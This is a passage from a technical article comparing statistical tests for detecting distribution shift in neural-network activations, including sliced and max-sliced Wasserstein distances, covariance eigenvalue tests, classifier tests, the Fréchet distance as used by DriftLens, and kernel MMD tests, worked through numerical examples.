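SW₂² ≈ (1/d) × [ |Δ|² + (√V_R − √V_C)² ],

where V_R and V_C are the total variances of the reference and current samples.

The formula needs no projections or sorting. In a test with 1,000 features and 10,000 vectors, it took 0.02 seconds, while Monte Carlo with 5,000 slices took more than 8 seconds and was less accurate. This result suggests that the sliced distance is poorly suited to detecting coordinated shifts, because the formula reduces two distributions over thousands of features to a distance between means and two totals.

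The formula contains no correlations, so if the means and the total variance stay the same, it gives 0 however the dependence between features changes. It also misses some changes that a feature-by-feature check would easily find. Suppose that half of 4,096 independent features go from variance 1 to 1.5 and the other half go from 1 to 0.5. The total is still 4,096, so the formula gives 0. A typical slice's variance does change by about 1 percent, but it would take more than 16,000 vectors just for the change in one slice to equal the sampling noise. Testing each feature's variance separately would reveal the shift with fewer than 100 vectors.

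Random slices dilute mean shifts but don't remove them. In Example A, where all 4,096 means move by 0.02 standard deviations, |Δ| is 1.28 and the sliced distance is 1.28/64 = 0.02, so a typical random slice moves by the same amount as a single feature. The sliced distance would also be 0.02 if one feature moved by 1.28 and the others did not move. Averaging over many slices helps. A monitor that adds up the squared displacements of 1,000 slice means needs about 320 vectors in Example A. With unlimited slices it needs 140, the same as the sum of squares, because the two methods then compute the same thing.

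### When features depend strongly on one another

The approximation requires the features to be weakly dependent. In their main result, Nadjahi and colleagues assume that the features form a sequence in which the covariances between features, and between their squares, shrink fast enough with distance along the sequence to have a finite sum. This condition is awkward to check for residual-stream dimensions because their order is arbitrary. The general error bound behind the result is easier to interpret, and is small when nearly all centered activation vectors have about the same length and two vectors drawn independently are nearly perpendicular.

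Nadjahi and colleagues prove that, under weak dependence, the error in the distance is at most a constant times d^(−1/8). For d = 4,096 features, this factor is 0.35, so the guarantee is weak. In their simulations, the error fell faster, at about d^(−0.35) for correlated sequences and between d^(−0.45) and d^(−0.7) for independent features. They also acknowledge that the weak dependence condition can be inappropriate for real data.

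When dependence is strong, random slices differ from one another and can detect part of a dependence shift. Suppose 4,096 independent Gaussian features of variance 1 change so that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The marginals and the total variance stay the same, so the formula still gives 0. But half of the total variance now lies along one direction. A slice's variance depends on how closely it aligns with that direction, and can be anything from 0.5 to several times the old value. The true sliced distance is about 0.29, and ten random slices and a few hundred vectors would be plenty to detect it.

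Real features may well lie between these extremes. Das and Chaudhari measured the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions that equals d only when variance is spread evenly in all directions. A 64-feature encoder, trained with LeJEPA's sliced criterion to spread its features evenly, had a ratio of 22.6 after 40 passes through the data and about 40 after 200 passes. A lower effective dimension makes random slices more sensitive to changes in the dominant directions. It also makes them less sensitive to changes in other directions, because the dominant directions supply most of the variance in nearly every slice. Rescaling each feature to variance 1 helps only if the imbalance comes from the features' scales and not from their correlations.

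### Example B under random slices

In Example B, every pair of features acquires a correlation of 0.001. The variance of the slice along θ becomes

1 + 0.001 × [(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₄₀₉₆)² − 1].

For a random direction, the sum of the weights is very close to a standard normal variable, so its square has mean 1 and variance about 2. The slice's variance therefore still averages 1, with a standard deviation across directions of about 0.001 × √2 ≈ 0.0014. It falls below 1 in about 68 percent of directions, but never by more than 0.001.

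Das and Chaudhari prove a general version. If each feature has variance 1 in the reference and the total variance does not change, the mean squared change in a random slice's variance is

2ω² / (d(d + 2)),

where ω² is the sum of the squared changes in all entries of the covariance matrix. In Example B, ω² is 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.001² ≈ 16.8, which gives 0.0014 again.

The change in one slice has to compete with sampling noise. The variance of n standard normal values has a standard error of √(2/n). For that to equal 0.0014, n must be a million. For 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent power, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors, so a single typical slice needs

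n ≈ 2 × 2.8² / 0.0014² ≈ 8 million vectors.

Averaging many slices improves on this. For each slice, take the squared deviation of its sample variance from 1. Without a shift, this has a mean of 2/n and a standard deviation of about 2.8/n. The shift adds 0.0014² = 0.000002. Averaging over 1,000 slices divides the standard deviation by √1,000 ≈ 32, to about 0.09/n. A one-sided test needs the signal to be about 2.5 of these standard deviations:

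n ≈ 2.5 × 0.09 / 0.000002 ≈ 110,000 vectors.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates that assume a perfectly known reference and a monitor that uses only slice variances. The full sliced Wasserstein distance is also affected by random fluctuations in each slice's mean and shape, which raise the required sample size to around 300,000. Estimating the reference from a sample of the same size as the current one doubles that requirement.

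With more slices, the required n falls further, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of slices, reaching about 11,000 vectors with 100,000 slices. But all the slices use the same data, so beyond several million they mostly repeat one another, and the required n levels off at about 1,500 vectors. By then, the monitor is computing a thousand times as many slices as Example A and Example B have features, and the covariance matrix would take much less computation.

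Das and Chaudhari report that larger batches made LeJEPA's criterion more discriminating, but extra slices did not. With 1,024 vectors instead of 256, the criterion correctly rejected the batches confined to 48 dimensions. This is compatible with the gain from averaging in Example B. Their theorem concerns the criterion's average value, which doesn't depend on the number of slices. Extra slices reduce the scatter around that average. With only 64 features, slices also start to repeat one another much sooner, and the confined batches had been tuned to pass.

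### Small distances and fixed thresholds

The true sliced distance in Example B is only about 0.0007. Whether a monitor can detect a distance this small depends on how much the measured distance varies when nothing has changed.

Two samples from the same distribution are never identical, so their measured distance is always above 0. With 1,000 slices and a million vectors in each sample, the squared distance would average roughly 7.5 millionths without a shift and 8 millionths in Example B. Without a shift, its standard deviation across pairs of samples would be about 0.12 millionths. The increase in Example B is therefore about four standard deviations, and a threshold based on unshifted data would usually detect it.

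A fixed threshold would miss the shift. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the distance exceeds 0.01. With a million vectors per sample, the measured distance is about 0.0027 without the shift and 0.0028 with it, so the alarm doesn't go off in either case. With 10,000 vectors per sample, the distance is about 0.025 even when nothing has changed, so the alarm always goes off. The population stability index had the same problem in Singh's simulation.

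In *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, Tran and Schreuder (2025) set the threshold by permutation. They pool the two samples, reassign the vectors at random to two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the sliced distance. They repeat this 200 times and raise an alarm if the original distance is above the 95th percentile of the recomputed distances. If nothing has shifted, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent at any sample size. In 2,000 trials with 60 features and only 50 vectors per sample, the rate was between 4.8 and 5.0 percent. The same projections can be reused for every reshuffle, which reduces computation.

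The guarantee holds only if the vectors are interchangeable when nothing has shifted. Vectors for tokens from the same document are not interchangeable, so a language-model monitor should reshuffle whole documents rather than individual tokens.

### How the required data grows with dimension

The sliced distance is known for needing far less data than the full Wasserstein distance in high dimensions. According to the summary of the theory in *Fast Approximation of the Generalized Sliced-Wasserstein Distance* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), the error in estimating the full distance from n vectors with d features shrinks as n^(−1/d), while the error for the sliced distance shrinks as n^(−1/2). With 4,096 features, halving the error takes four times as much data for the sliced distance and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times as much for the full distance. Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2020) proved in *Statistical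 and Topological Properties of Sliced Probability Divergences* that, under mild conditions, the amount of data needed to estimate a sliced distance does not depend on the dimension.

*Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues, 2022) makes the constants explicit for log-concave distributions, a class of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussians. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the expected distance between a sample of size n and its source is at most proportional to √(v/n), where v is the largest variance along any direction. If the mean shift and v stay bounded, the Monte Carlo error from using L slices is proportional to 1/√(Ld), where d is the number of features. Estimating the distance accurately therefore takes fewer slices as the number of features grows, which the paper calls a "blessing of dimensionality".

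In high dimensions, fewer random slices are enough to estimate the sliced Wasserstein distance, but this doesn't make shifts easier to detect. Fewer are enough because the slices resemble one another, which is also why they carry so little information about dependence. The distance also shrinks as the number of features grows. A mean displacement of length 1.28 gives a sliced distance of 0.16 with 64 features and 0.02 with 4,096. Estimation error can therefore hide a shift even if the error doesn't grow with dimension.

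Tran and Schreuder's guarantee has the same limitation. They prove that their test has high power once SWₚᵖ exceeds a constant divided by the square root of the smaller of n and L, and that no test can improve on the n^(−1/2) rate in the worst case. The number of slices, L, should therefore grow in proportion to n to get the full benefit of more data. But the rate is stated in terms of sliced distance, and a large dependence shift can have a tiny sliced distance.

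In one of their experiments, they raised the standard deviation of two out of 60 features from 1 to 2.7. The sliced test did about as well there as standard kernel tests, which compare samples using similarity scores between pairs of vectors. It also worked on images of the digit 6 with 15 percent of 9s mixed in. When they shifted only the mean, however, it did worse than a direct comparison of the two mean vectors. Adding slices steadily increased the test's power but took more computation.

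More elaborate slices also dilute the shift. Le and colleagues show that slices that are polynomials in the features are equivalent to ordinary slices of a longer vector containing every product of a given degree. For degree 3, that vector includes the product of the three coins, whose mean goes from 0 to 1 when the third coin becomes the product of the other two. The dependence shift therefore becomes a mean shift. But with 4,096 features, the longer vector has about 11.5 billion entries, and a random direction gives that one product almost no weight.

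In Example B, the variance rises fivefold along the direction that weights all features equally, but a typical random direction has a cosine of only about 1/64 with it. Computing a maximum-sliced distance involves searching for such a direction instead of sampling directions at random.

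## Looking for the direction that changed most

The maximum-sliced Wasserstein distance uses the same slices as the sliced distance, but takes the largest value instead of the average:

max-SW₂ = the maximum, over all directions θ of length 1, of W₂ between the two samples' slices along θ.

*Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (Deshpande, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the max-sliced distance for training image generators. Its motivating example has two Gaussians that differ only in their means. Random slices dilute the difference, so a generator trained on them corrects its mean very slowly. Training on a single slice along the direction in which the means differ was enough to fix the problem.

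The two distances differ most when there are many features:

| Shift | Average over slices | Maximum over slices |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, correlation flips from +0.8 to −0.8 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Example A (4,096 means move by 0.02) | 0.02 | 1.28 |
| Example B (4,096 features, every correlation becomes 0.001) | 0.0007 | 1.26 |

These are true distances, without sampling noise. In Examples A and B, the best direction weights all the features equally.

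The maximum also detects changes that don't alter the covariance matrix. When the third of three coins becomes the product of the other two, the distance along the direction that weights the coins equally is 0.82. Adding 4,096 unrelated features doesn't reduce this distance.

However, a program has to find that direction. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to do this in general, because the distance depends on the order of the projected values, which changes with the direction. A program that improves its direction step by step can get stuck at a local maximum. *Markovian Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2023) points out that the computed value might then not be a valid distance, and *Energy-Based Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2023) describes the method as often unstable in practice. The hidden coins would be especially hard to find, since a random starting direction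 gives almost no information about which way to move.

In *Kernel Landmark*, Karahan, Riaz and Brockmeier make the search exact by restricting it to one slice per data point and trying every slice. Each slice scores all the vectors by their similarity to its data point. They tested this on samples of handwritten digits in which one digit was too rare. In their preliminary results, the method detected simple shifts better than a standard kernel test.

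Even a perfect search for the direction that changed most may find only a tiny change when the distributions differ much more overall. *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (Niles-Weed and Shkrob, 2026) constructs pairs of distributions over d features whose full Wasserstein distance is at least ϱ, for any small enough ϱ, but whose maximum-sliced distance is at most a constant times ϱ^(1+d/2). The construction spreads the difference over many thin discs that face different ways, so each direction reveals only a few of them. With ten features and ϱ = 0.1, ϱ^(1+d/2) is one millionth. This is a worst case, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary drift to resemble it.

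### Whitening and the largest eigenvalue

The search becomes easy if the monitor looks only for changes in variance. The first step is whitening, which rotates and rescales the centered activation vectors so that the reference sample has variance 1 in every direction. The same transformation turns the current covariance matrix into

R = Σ_R^(−1/2) Σ_C Σ_R^(−1/2),

where Σ_R and Σ_C are the covariance matrices of the reference and current samples. The largest eigenvalue of R is the largest variance that the whitened current sample has in any direction, and the matching eigenvector gives the direction. The smallest eigenvalue does the same for the direction that shrank most. If the covariance hasn't changed, every eigenvalue is 1.

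For the two features whose correlation flips, the variance along the unit vector in the direction of their difference rises from 0.2 to 1.8, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.8/0.2 = 9.

In Example B, the reference covariance is already the identity. The current covariance has 1s on the diagonal and 0.001 everywhere else. Multiplying it by a vector of ones gives 1 + 4,095 × 0.001 = 5.095 in every position, so this vector, which weights all features equally, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5.095. The variance in every perpendicular direction is 0.999.

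A monitor has to estimate these eigenvalues from n vectors, and with many features the estimates are far too spread out. If nothing has changed, the largest sample eigenvalue is close to

(1 + √(d/n))²,

which is about 25 for 4,096 features and 250 vectors. The true value is 1.

Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché worked out in 2005 when a real change stands out from this noise. (They studied complex-valued data, and later work extended the result to real data.) Suppose one true eigenvalue is ℓ and all the others are 1. In the limit of large d and n, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if

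ℓ > 1 + √(d/n).

Above this threshold, it settles near ℓ × (1 + (d/n)/(ℓ − 1)). Below the threshold, it stays at the edge of the noise, as if nothing had happened. Solving for n gives

n > d/(ℓ − 1)² = 4,096/4.095² ≈ 244.

In Example B, the largest sample eigenvalue begins to separate from the noise at about 250 vectors. The gap is still small at 500 vectors, where the noise reaches about 14.9 and the shifted eigenvalue is about 15.3. At 1,000 vectors, the values are 9.1 and 10.2, and the shift is clear.

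The test needs roughly 450 vectors for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power, although the approximations behind that figure are crude so close to the threshold. A monitor that averages 1,000 random slices would need about 110,000 vectors.

### Estimating the reference covariance

The calculation so far assumes that the engineers know the reference covariance exactly, but they have to estimate it, and whitening requires inverting the estimate. The estimate can't be inverted if there are fewer reference vectors than features. If there are only slightly more, the estimate greatly understates the variance in some directions. Whitening then stretches those directions too much, which creates large eigenvalues even when the activations haven't shifted.

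Qinwen Wang and Jianfeng Yao published the corresponding threshold in 2017. With y = d/n_R for the reference sample and c = d/n_C for the current one, it is

ℓ > (1 + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y).

For Example B, this gives:

| Reference vectors | Current vectors needed for separation |
|---|---|
| Covariance known exactly | 244 |
| 100,000 | 260 |
| 10,000 | 665 |
| 6,000 | Never separates |

The last row matters most for planning a monitor. With fewer than about 6,300 reference vectors, the largest eigenvalue won't stand out, however much current data there is. Reference vectors are usually easy to collect before deployment, so it makes sense to collect far more of them than there are features.

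Another option is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix so that no direction looks too narrow. Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes*, allow for this in a monitor that examines all the eigenvalues of R. One of their four statistics is

½ × sum over all eigenvalues of (λ − log λ − 1),

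which is 0 only if every eigenvalue is 1. To set the threshold, they repeatedly simulate both a reference and a current sample from a Gaussian with the estimated reference covariance, and recompute everything, including any shrinkage. The threshold then accounts for errors in both estimates. It also depends on the Gaussian assumption, so heavy-tailed activations could cause extra false alarms.

Their simulations used only 10 features, with 500 reference vectors and 50 current ones. This statistic was the most powerful of the four when all variances rose together, but all four lost power when only one or two eigenvalues changed, which is essentially what happens in Example B. As with separate features, a maximum is better than a sum when only a few directions change. Without shrinkage, the logarithm becomes infinite if the current sample has fewer vectors than features, so 450 vectors would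 not be enough to compute the statistic in Example B.

*A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection* (2026) also combines all the eigenvalues instead of using only the largest. It uses the ratio of two estimated covariance matrices and accumulates evidence as new vectors arrive.

### What the search costs

In Example B, the variance along the changed direction rises fivefold, so the engineers would need only about 5 vectors to detect the change if they already knew which direction to check. If they had to search for the direction, they would need about 450.

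We need the extra vectors because the search also finds patterns in noise. Suppose we draw 250 vectors from the reference distribution and measure the variance along the direction of any one of them. The true variance is 1, but that vector has a squared length of about 4,096, so it alone adds 4,096/250 ≈ 16 to the sample variance. The search will find a direction that appears to have changed at least this much, even though the distribution is the same.

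Boedihardjo (2024), in *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, proves a general version for the distance based on W₁. If a distribution has mean 0, the expected maximum-sliced distance between it and a sample of n vectors drawn from it is at least

(average vector length) / (2√2 × √n).

For 4,096 features with variance 1, the average length is about 64, so the noise is at least 22.6/√n. The true W₁ version of the distance in Example B is about 1.0, so the noise alone exceeds it until n reaches about 500.

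Boedihardjo's upper bound has nearly the same form and contains no separate factor for the dimension d. But vectors get longer as features are added. If each feature has variance 1, their length grows as √d, so the number of vectors needed to keep the noise at a given level is proportional to d.

*Adjusted Wasserstein distances for bridging empirical and true distributions* (2026) states that the maximum-sliced distance has the same sample complexity as the ordinary sliced distance and is more sensitive in experiments. The first claim is true only in a loose sense. Deshpande and colleagues prove that, for Gaussians that differ only in their means, the number of vectors each distance needs grows no faster than some power of the dimension. The two distances can still need very different numbers of vectors.

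An engineer therefore can't search for the best direction and then test it as if it had been the only candidate. One safe approach is to set the threshold by permutation, as with random slices, and repeat the entire search after every shuffle. Noise then inflates the threshold as much as it inflates the original result, but repeating the search multiplies the computation by the number of shuffles.

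Alternatively, one can search for the direction in one part of the data and test it in another. In Example B, a search with 500 current vectors and a known reference finds a direction whose cosine with the true one is about 0.41, compared with 1/64 for a typical random direction. The variance along it appears to be about 15 in those 500 vectors but is 1.7 in fresh ones. That is still well above 1, and about 40 fresh vectors would be enough for a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power.

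### Training a classifier to tell old from new

A classifier two-sample test splits the data the same way. The monitor labels every reference vector "old" and every current vector "new", trains a classifier on half of each sample, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distribution hasn't changed, the labels are meaningless and the expected accuracy is 50 percent. With 1,000 test vectors, half of them old, an accuracy above about 52.6 percent would raise an alarm at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

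A classifier can combine features in any way its design allows, but it needs enough data to learn the right combination, as Koch and colleagues found with retinal photographs.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and compares it with a cutoff, so its weights define a direction. It suits mean shifts well. In Example A, a simple version uses the difference between the two training means as its weights. With about 500 vectors in each sample, half for training and half for testing, it would be about 56 percent accurate, which is enough for 80 percent power. Perfect weights would give the best possible accuracy, 74 percent. The sum of squares from the feature-by-feature tests would need about 280 vectors in each sample, so learning the direction takes a bit less than twice as much data.

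The same approach fails completely in Example B. Suppose the monitor trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on equal numbers of old and new vectors. The classifier's loss function is convex, so any point where the slope is zero is a global minimum. When all the weights are zero, the slope is proportional to the difference between the two samples' means. A pure change in correlation doesn't affect the means, so the best solution is to set every weight to zero and guess. The classifier gets closer to this solution as it trains on more data.

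A linear classifier can do better in Example B if it adds up all the features, divides by 64, and labels a vector "new" when the result is above 1.42. It is right 59 percent of the time because the new sums are more spread out. Ordinary training doesn't find this classifier because the wider spread produces just as many extreme sums on the negative side, which pull the weights the other way. For the same reason, the AUROC of any linear score is exactly 0.5 here.

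Ignoring the sign of the sum raises the accuracy to 69 percent, which is about the best any classifier can do on Example B. To learn such a rule, the classifier has to be nonlinear or receive the squares and products of features as additional inputs. With those inputs, a linear classifier can detect a change in correlation because it changes the mean of a product. But 4,096 features have more than eight million pairwise products, so the classifier would need a lot of data or some way to limit the search.

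### Comparing means and covariances with the Fréchet distance

A monitor can also compare all directions at once, by summarizing each sample with its mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared Fréchet distance between the two summaries is

|μ_R − μ_C|² + trace(Σ_R + Σ_C − 2(Σ_R Σ_C)^(1/2)),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two Gaussians, this is exactly the square of the full Wasserstein distance.

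The squared distance is 1.64 in Example A and 1.58 in Example B, so by this measure the mean shift and the dependence shift are about equally large. For the two features whose correlation flips, the squared distance is 1.6, even though their means and variances don't change.

Sampling noise is a serious problem at full width. With 10,000 current vectors and a perfectly known reference, noise alone would add more than 400 to the squared distance. But the amount is nearly the same for every sample of that size, so an operator can estimate it from periods without drift and set the monitor's threshold to account for it.

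DriftLens, a monitor for deep classifiers of text, images and audio, does this. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, take activation vectors from a late layer, typically with 768 features, and keep only the first 150 principal components. They store the mean and covariance of the reduced vectors, which amount to 11,475 distinct numbers however large the reference sample is. They also store a separate mean and covariance for each class the network predicts, usually with 75 directions, so that an alarm can show which classes changed. (The paper describes the distance as measuring the means and the "diagonal elements of the covariance", but the formula uses the full matrices.)

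To set the threshold, DriftLens draws 10,000 random windows from data without drift and computes each window's distance from the reference. It then discards the largest 1 percent of these distances and uses the largest remaining distance as the threshold.

The researchers tested DriftLens on 17 combinations of dataset and network. They created drift by blurring images or by adding inputs from an unfamiliar class, a different group of people or a different accent. Drifted inputs usually made up 5 to 20 percent of a window. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024) give the detailed results in a longer preprint. When 5 percent of the news articles in each 1,000-article window were on a new topic, DriftLens detected 98 percent of the drifted windows, a feature-by-feature Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected 3 percent, and a kernel test detected none. On photographs of faces, DriftLens detected only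 4 percent of drifted windows when 5 percent of the faces were from new ethnic groups, but 95 percent when 20 percent were.

The main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on windows without drift and one averaged over four levels of drift. In the ten main cases, DriftLens averaged 0.82 on the larger datasets and 0.92 on the smaller ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 for the best competitors. In the other seven cases, which repeated some of the tasks with different networks, DriftLens led by 0.91 to 0.79 on the larger datasets but only 0.74 to 0.72 on the smaller ones. It was also at least five times faster than the alternatives, taking at most 0.2 seconds per window on a laptop, even with 500,000 reference vectors.

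Part of DriftLens's lead probably comes from its threshold rather than its distance measure. The competing tests compared new windows directly with the network's training data. Networks often produce somewhat different activations for examples they trained on, and in some cases several of these tests raised an alarm on every window without drift. DriftLens also used the training data as its reference, but it set its threshold on separate test data, so the threshold already allowed for this difference.

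The method's false-alarm rate was sometimes well above the intended 1 percent. On newsgroup posts, it rose from 8 percent with windows of 250 posts to 16 percent with windows of 1,000. In one image task, it rose from 3 percent with 5,850 reference images to 42 percent with only a fifth of them.

It is also unclear how much the covariance contributed, because none of the tests changed only the correlations between features. In five cases, Greco and colleagues replaced the Fréchet distance with other measures, including the Mahalanobis distance, which in its usual form compares only the means and uses the covariance for scaling. In the newsgroup case, the Mahalanobis version raised an alarm on every window. In the other four, it averaged 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the Fréchet distance. Most of the simulated drift therefore seems to have moved the means enough to be detectable without comparing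 covariances.

Reducing the vectors to 150 directions could also hide a dependence shift. In Example B, every direction has the same variance in the reference, so the choice of directions would be arbitrary. On average, the 150 directions would capture 3.7 percent of the squared length of the direction that changed. The largest eigenvalue among them would be about 1.15 instead of 5.1, and separating it from the noise would take about 6,700 vectors, compared with 244 at full width. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so a shift in one of the dominant directions would still be present after the reduction.

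Greco and colleagues acknowledge that their Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. It is exactly 0 when the third coin becomes the product of the other two.

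## Tests on the whole distribution, and controlled comparisons with feature-by-feature tests

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole joint distributions, so it can detect the change in the three coins that the Fréchet distance misses. It scores the similarity of pairs of vectors, and with a suitable scoring function it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

### Three average similarities

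The scoring function is the kernel. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²),

which gives identical vectors a score of 1 and distant ones a score near 0. The width σ determines how quickly the score falls with distance. MMD combines three averages:

MMD² = (average k between two reference vectors) + (average k between two current vectors) − 2 × (average k between a reference vector and a current one).

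If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and cancel out.

In the three-coin example with σ = 1, two vectors that differ in one coin are a distance of 2 apart and have a similarity of 0.135. Vectors that differ in more coins have a similarity close to zero. The reference sample contains all eight combinations of +1 and −1, and its average similarity is 0.183. In the current sample, the third coin is the product of the other two, so only four combinations occur. Two vectors from this sample are therefore identical more often, and their average similarity is 0.264. The average similarity between the samples is 0.183, so MMD² = 0.183 + 0.264 − 2 × 0.183 = 0.081. For the two features whose correlation flips from +0.8 to −0.8, the average similarity is 0.394 within each sample and 0.333 between them, so MMD² is 0.12.

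A kernel is "characteristic" if its MMD is above 0 for every pair of different distributions. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) lists the Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels as examples. For the Gaussian kernel, MMD² equals the average squared difference between the two distributions' characteristic functions, taken over random vectors ξ whose coordinates are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/σ. If two distributions differ, their characteristic functions differ at some point and, by continuity, in a small region around it. Since ξ has some chance of falling in any such region, the average is above 0. Characteristic functions also explain why slices in every direction determine a distribution.

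### Thresholds from shuffled samples

An MMD value means little by itself, because values from different kernels aren't comparable. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) therefore compares kernels by the power of a permutation test. The shuffling works as it does for the sliced distance, and Hinder and colleagues keep the computation fairly small by writing MMD² as a matrix product. The program computes the similarity of every pair of pooled vectors once and stores the results in a matrix K. Each of the n reference vectors gets a weight of 1/n, and each of the m current vectors gets a weight of −1/m. Multiplying K by the list of weights on both sides gives MMD². A shuffle changes only the weights, so the similarities never have to be recomputed. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that the guarantee on false alarms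 still holds if the program tries only a random selection of the possible shuffles. Other methods often rely on approximations that hold only for large samples. Hinder and colleagues found that one such method, based on the statistic's higher moments, was less robust, so they used 2,500 shuffles instead. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a test that needs no shuffling. It loses a factor of about √2 in power but runs hundreds of times faster.

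### Why width and dimension matter

A characteristic kernel guarantees detection only with unlimited data. Rabanser and colleagues warn that kernel tests lose power badly as the number of features grows. Examples A and B show how.

A common default sets σ to the median distance between the pooled vectors. With 4,096 independent features of variance 1, nearly all pairs are about 90 apart, so nearly all of them score about 0.61. Treating all vectors as equally long, the kernel is approximately

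k(x, y) ≈ 0.61 × (1 + x·y / 8,192 + (x·y)² / (2 × 8,192²) + …).

The x·y term compares the two samples' means, and the (x·y)² term compares the averages of all products of two features, which include the correlations. A typical x·y has a magnitude of about 64, which makes the squared term about 250 times smaller than the x·y term, so the default kernel compares almost only means. MMD² is about 0.00012 in Example A, where every mean moves by 0.02, and about 1,600 times smaller in Example B, where every pair of features acquires a correlation of 0.001. The two shifts are about equally large by Fréchet distance.

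A different kernel can reverse the order. These are rough numbers of vectors needed in each sample for 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent power:

| Kernel | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 90 (the median distance) | 280 | 440,000 |
| Gaussian, σ = 9 | 450 | 8,000 |
| Squared dot product, (x·y)² | 15,000 | 2,500 |

The narrower Gaussian kernel needs 55 times less data in Example B and is only somewhat worse in Example A. Narrowing it much further makes the test worse, because hardly any two vectors are then close enough to contribute. The squared dot product is the best of the three in Example B, but it isn't characteristic, and it gives exactly 0 for the coins.

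Engineers usually don't know which shift to expect, so they can't know the best kernel width in advance. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) mentions methods that choose the kernel's parameters by maximizing a signal-to-noise ratio. The monitor should choose them on data that isn't used for the test, for the same reason that it shouldn't search for the most changed direction and test it on the same vectors.

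Even the default bandwidth, the "median heuristic", is ambiguous. Rabanser and colleagues print a kernel that divides the squared distance by the median distance instead of by twice the square of the median distance. In Examples A and B, that would correspond to σ ≈ 6.7 instead of 90. Two monitors described as using the median heuristic could therefore have very different power.

### Random Fourier features

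To detect Example B at the default width, an exact MMD test would need a kernel matrix for 880,000 pooled vectors. That matrix would take about 3 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007, a shortcut that uses the link with characteristic functions. The program draws D random vectors ξ, computes cos(ξ·x) and sin(ξ·x) for every activation vector x, and averages each over the reference sample and over the current sample. For each ξ, it adds the squared difference between the two cosine averages to the squared difference between the two sine averages. The mean of these D sums estimates MMD². Computation grows linearly with the number of activation vectors instead of quadratically, and a new batch requires only one pass through the data.

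Each ξ·x is a projection onto a random direction, so this method shares the weaknesses of random slices. With thousands of features, each projection contains little information about dependence, and a fixed set of projections leaves some shifts undetectable.

### When only the correlations change

Hinder and colleagues compared these tests in 2023 on artificial data streams with two kinds of correlation-only drift. In one, the covariance of two Gaussian features changes sign, by default from 0.125 to −0.125 or the reverse. In the other, the points fill two overlapping squares, and the pattern rotates by 90 degrees. By default, they added three noise features to the two that drift. They generated 500 streams for each setting, each with 750 points and a change at a random time, and ran the tests on windows of 150 or 250 points.

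On both correlation datasets, the feature-by-feature Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had an AUROC close to 0.5, as the zero-power proof predicts. Logistic regression trained to tell old points from new was also no better than guessing on these datasets, as in Example B. The kernel methods performed much more consistently across correlation drift and ordinary mean drift.

The choice of joint method also affected the results. When the squares rotate, the change shows up in the corners that become empty or full. A random forest, which divides the space with cuts parallel to the axes, detected small changes of this kind in 150-point windows better than any of the MMD tests. On the Gaussian data, a nearest-neighbor classifier did better than the forest. Detection also depended on where each window was split. Plain MMD split it in the middle, so if the change came elsewhere, one half contained a mixture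 of old and new points. ShapeDD uses the same MMD test but first searches for the most likely moment of change, and it detected much weaker drift.

Adding noise features hurt every method. With MMD, drifting samples became harder to distinguish from ordinary ones, while with the feature-by-feature test, ordinary samples began to look as though they had drifted. The Bonferroni correction addresses this second problem.

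In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) started with 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then gave every pair the same correlation, as in Example B. Their data at American Express are too large for exact kernel tests, so they designed a batched version. It divides the training, reference and current data into small batches. For each set of three batches, it measures the distance from the training batch to each of the other two. A paired t-test then checks whether the two distances differ on average.

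They tried this with MMD and with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probable vectors are, on average, under their own distribution than under the other one. They estimated the KL divergence from the distances between nearest neighbors. The table gives the percentage of shifts that each test missed in 100 simulations:

| Test | Vectors | Correlation 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
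|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature by feature | 87,900 | 91 | 93 | 98 | 99 |
| Batched MMD | 10,000 | 63 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Batched KL | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature by feature | 5,000 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Batched MMD | 5,000 | 79 | 55 | 37 | 23 |
| Batched KL | 5,000 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

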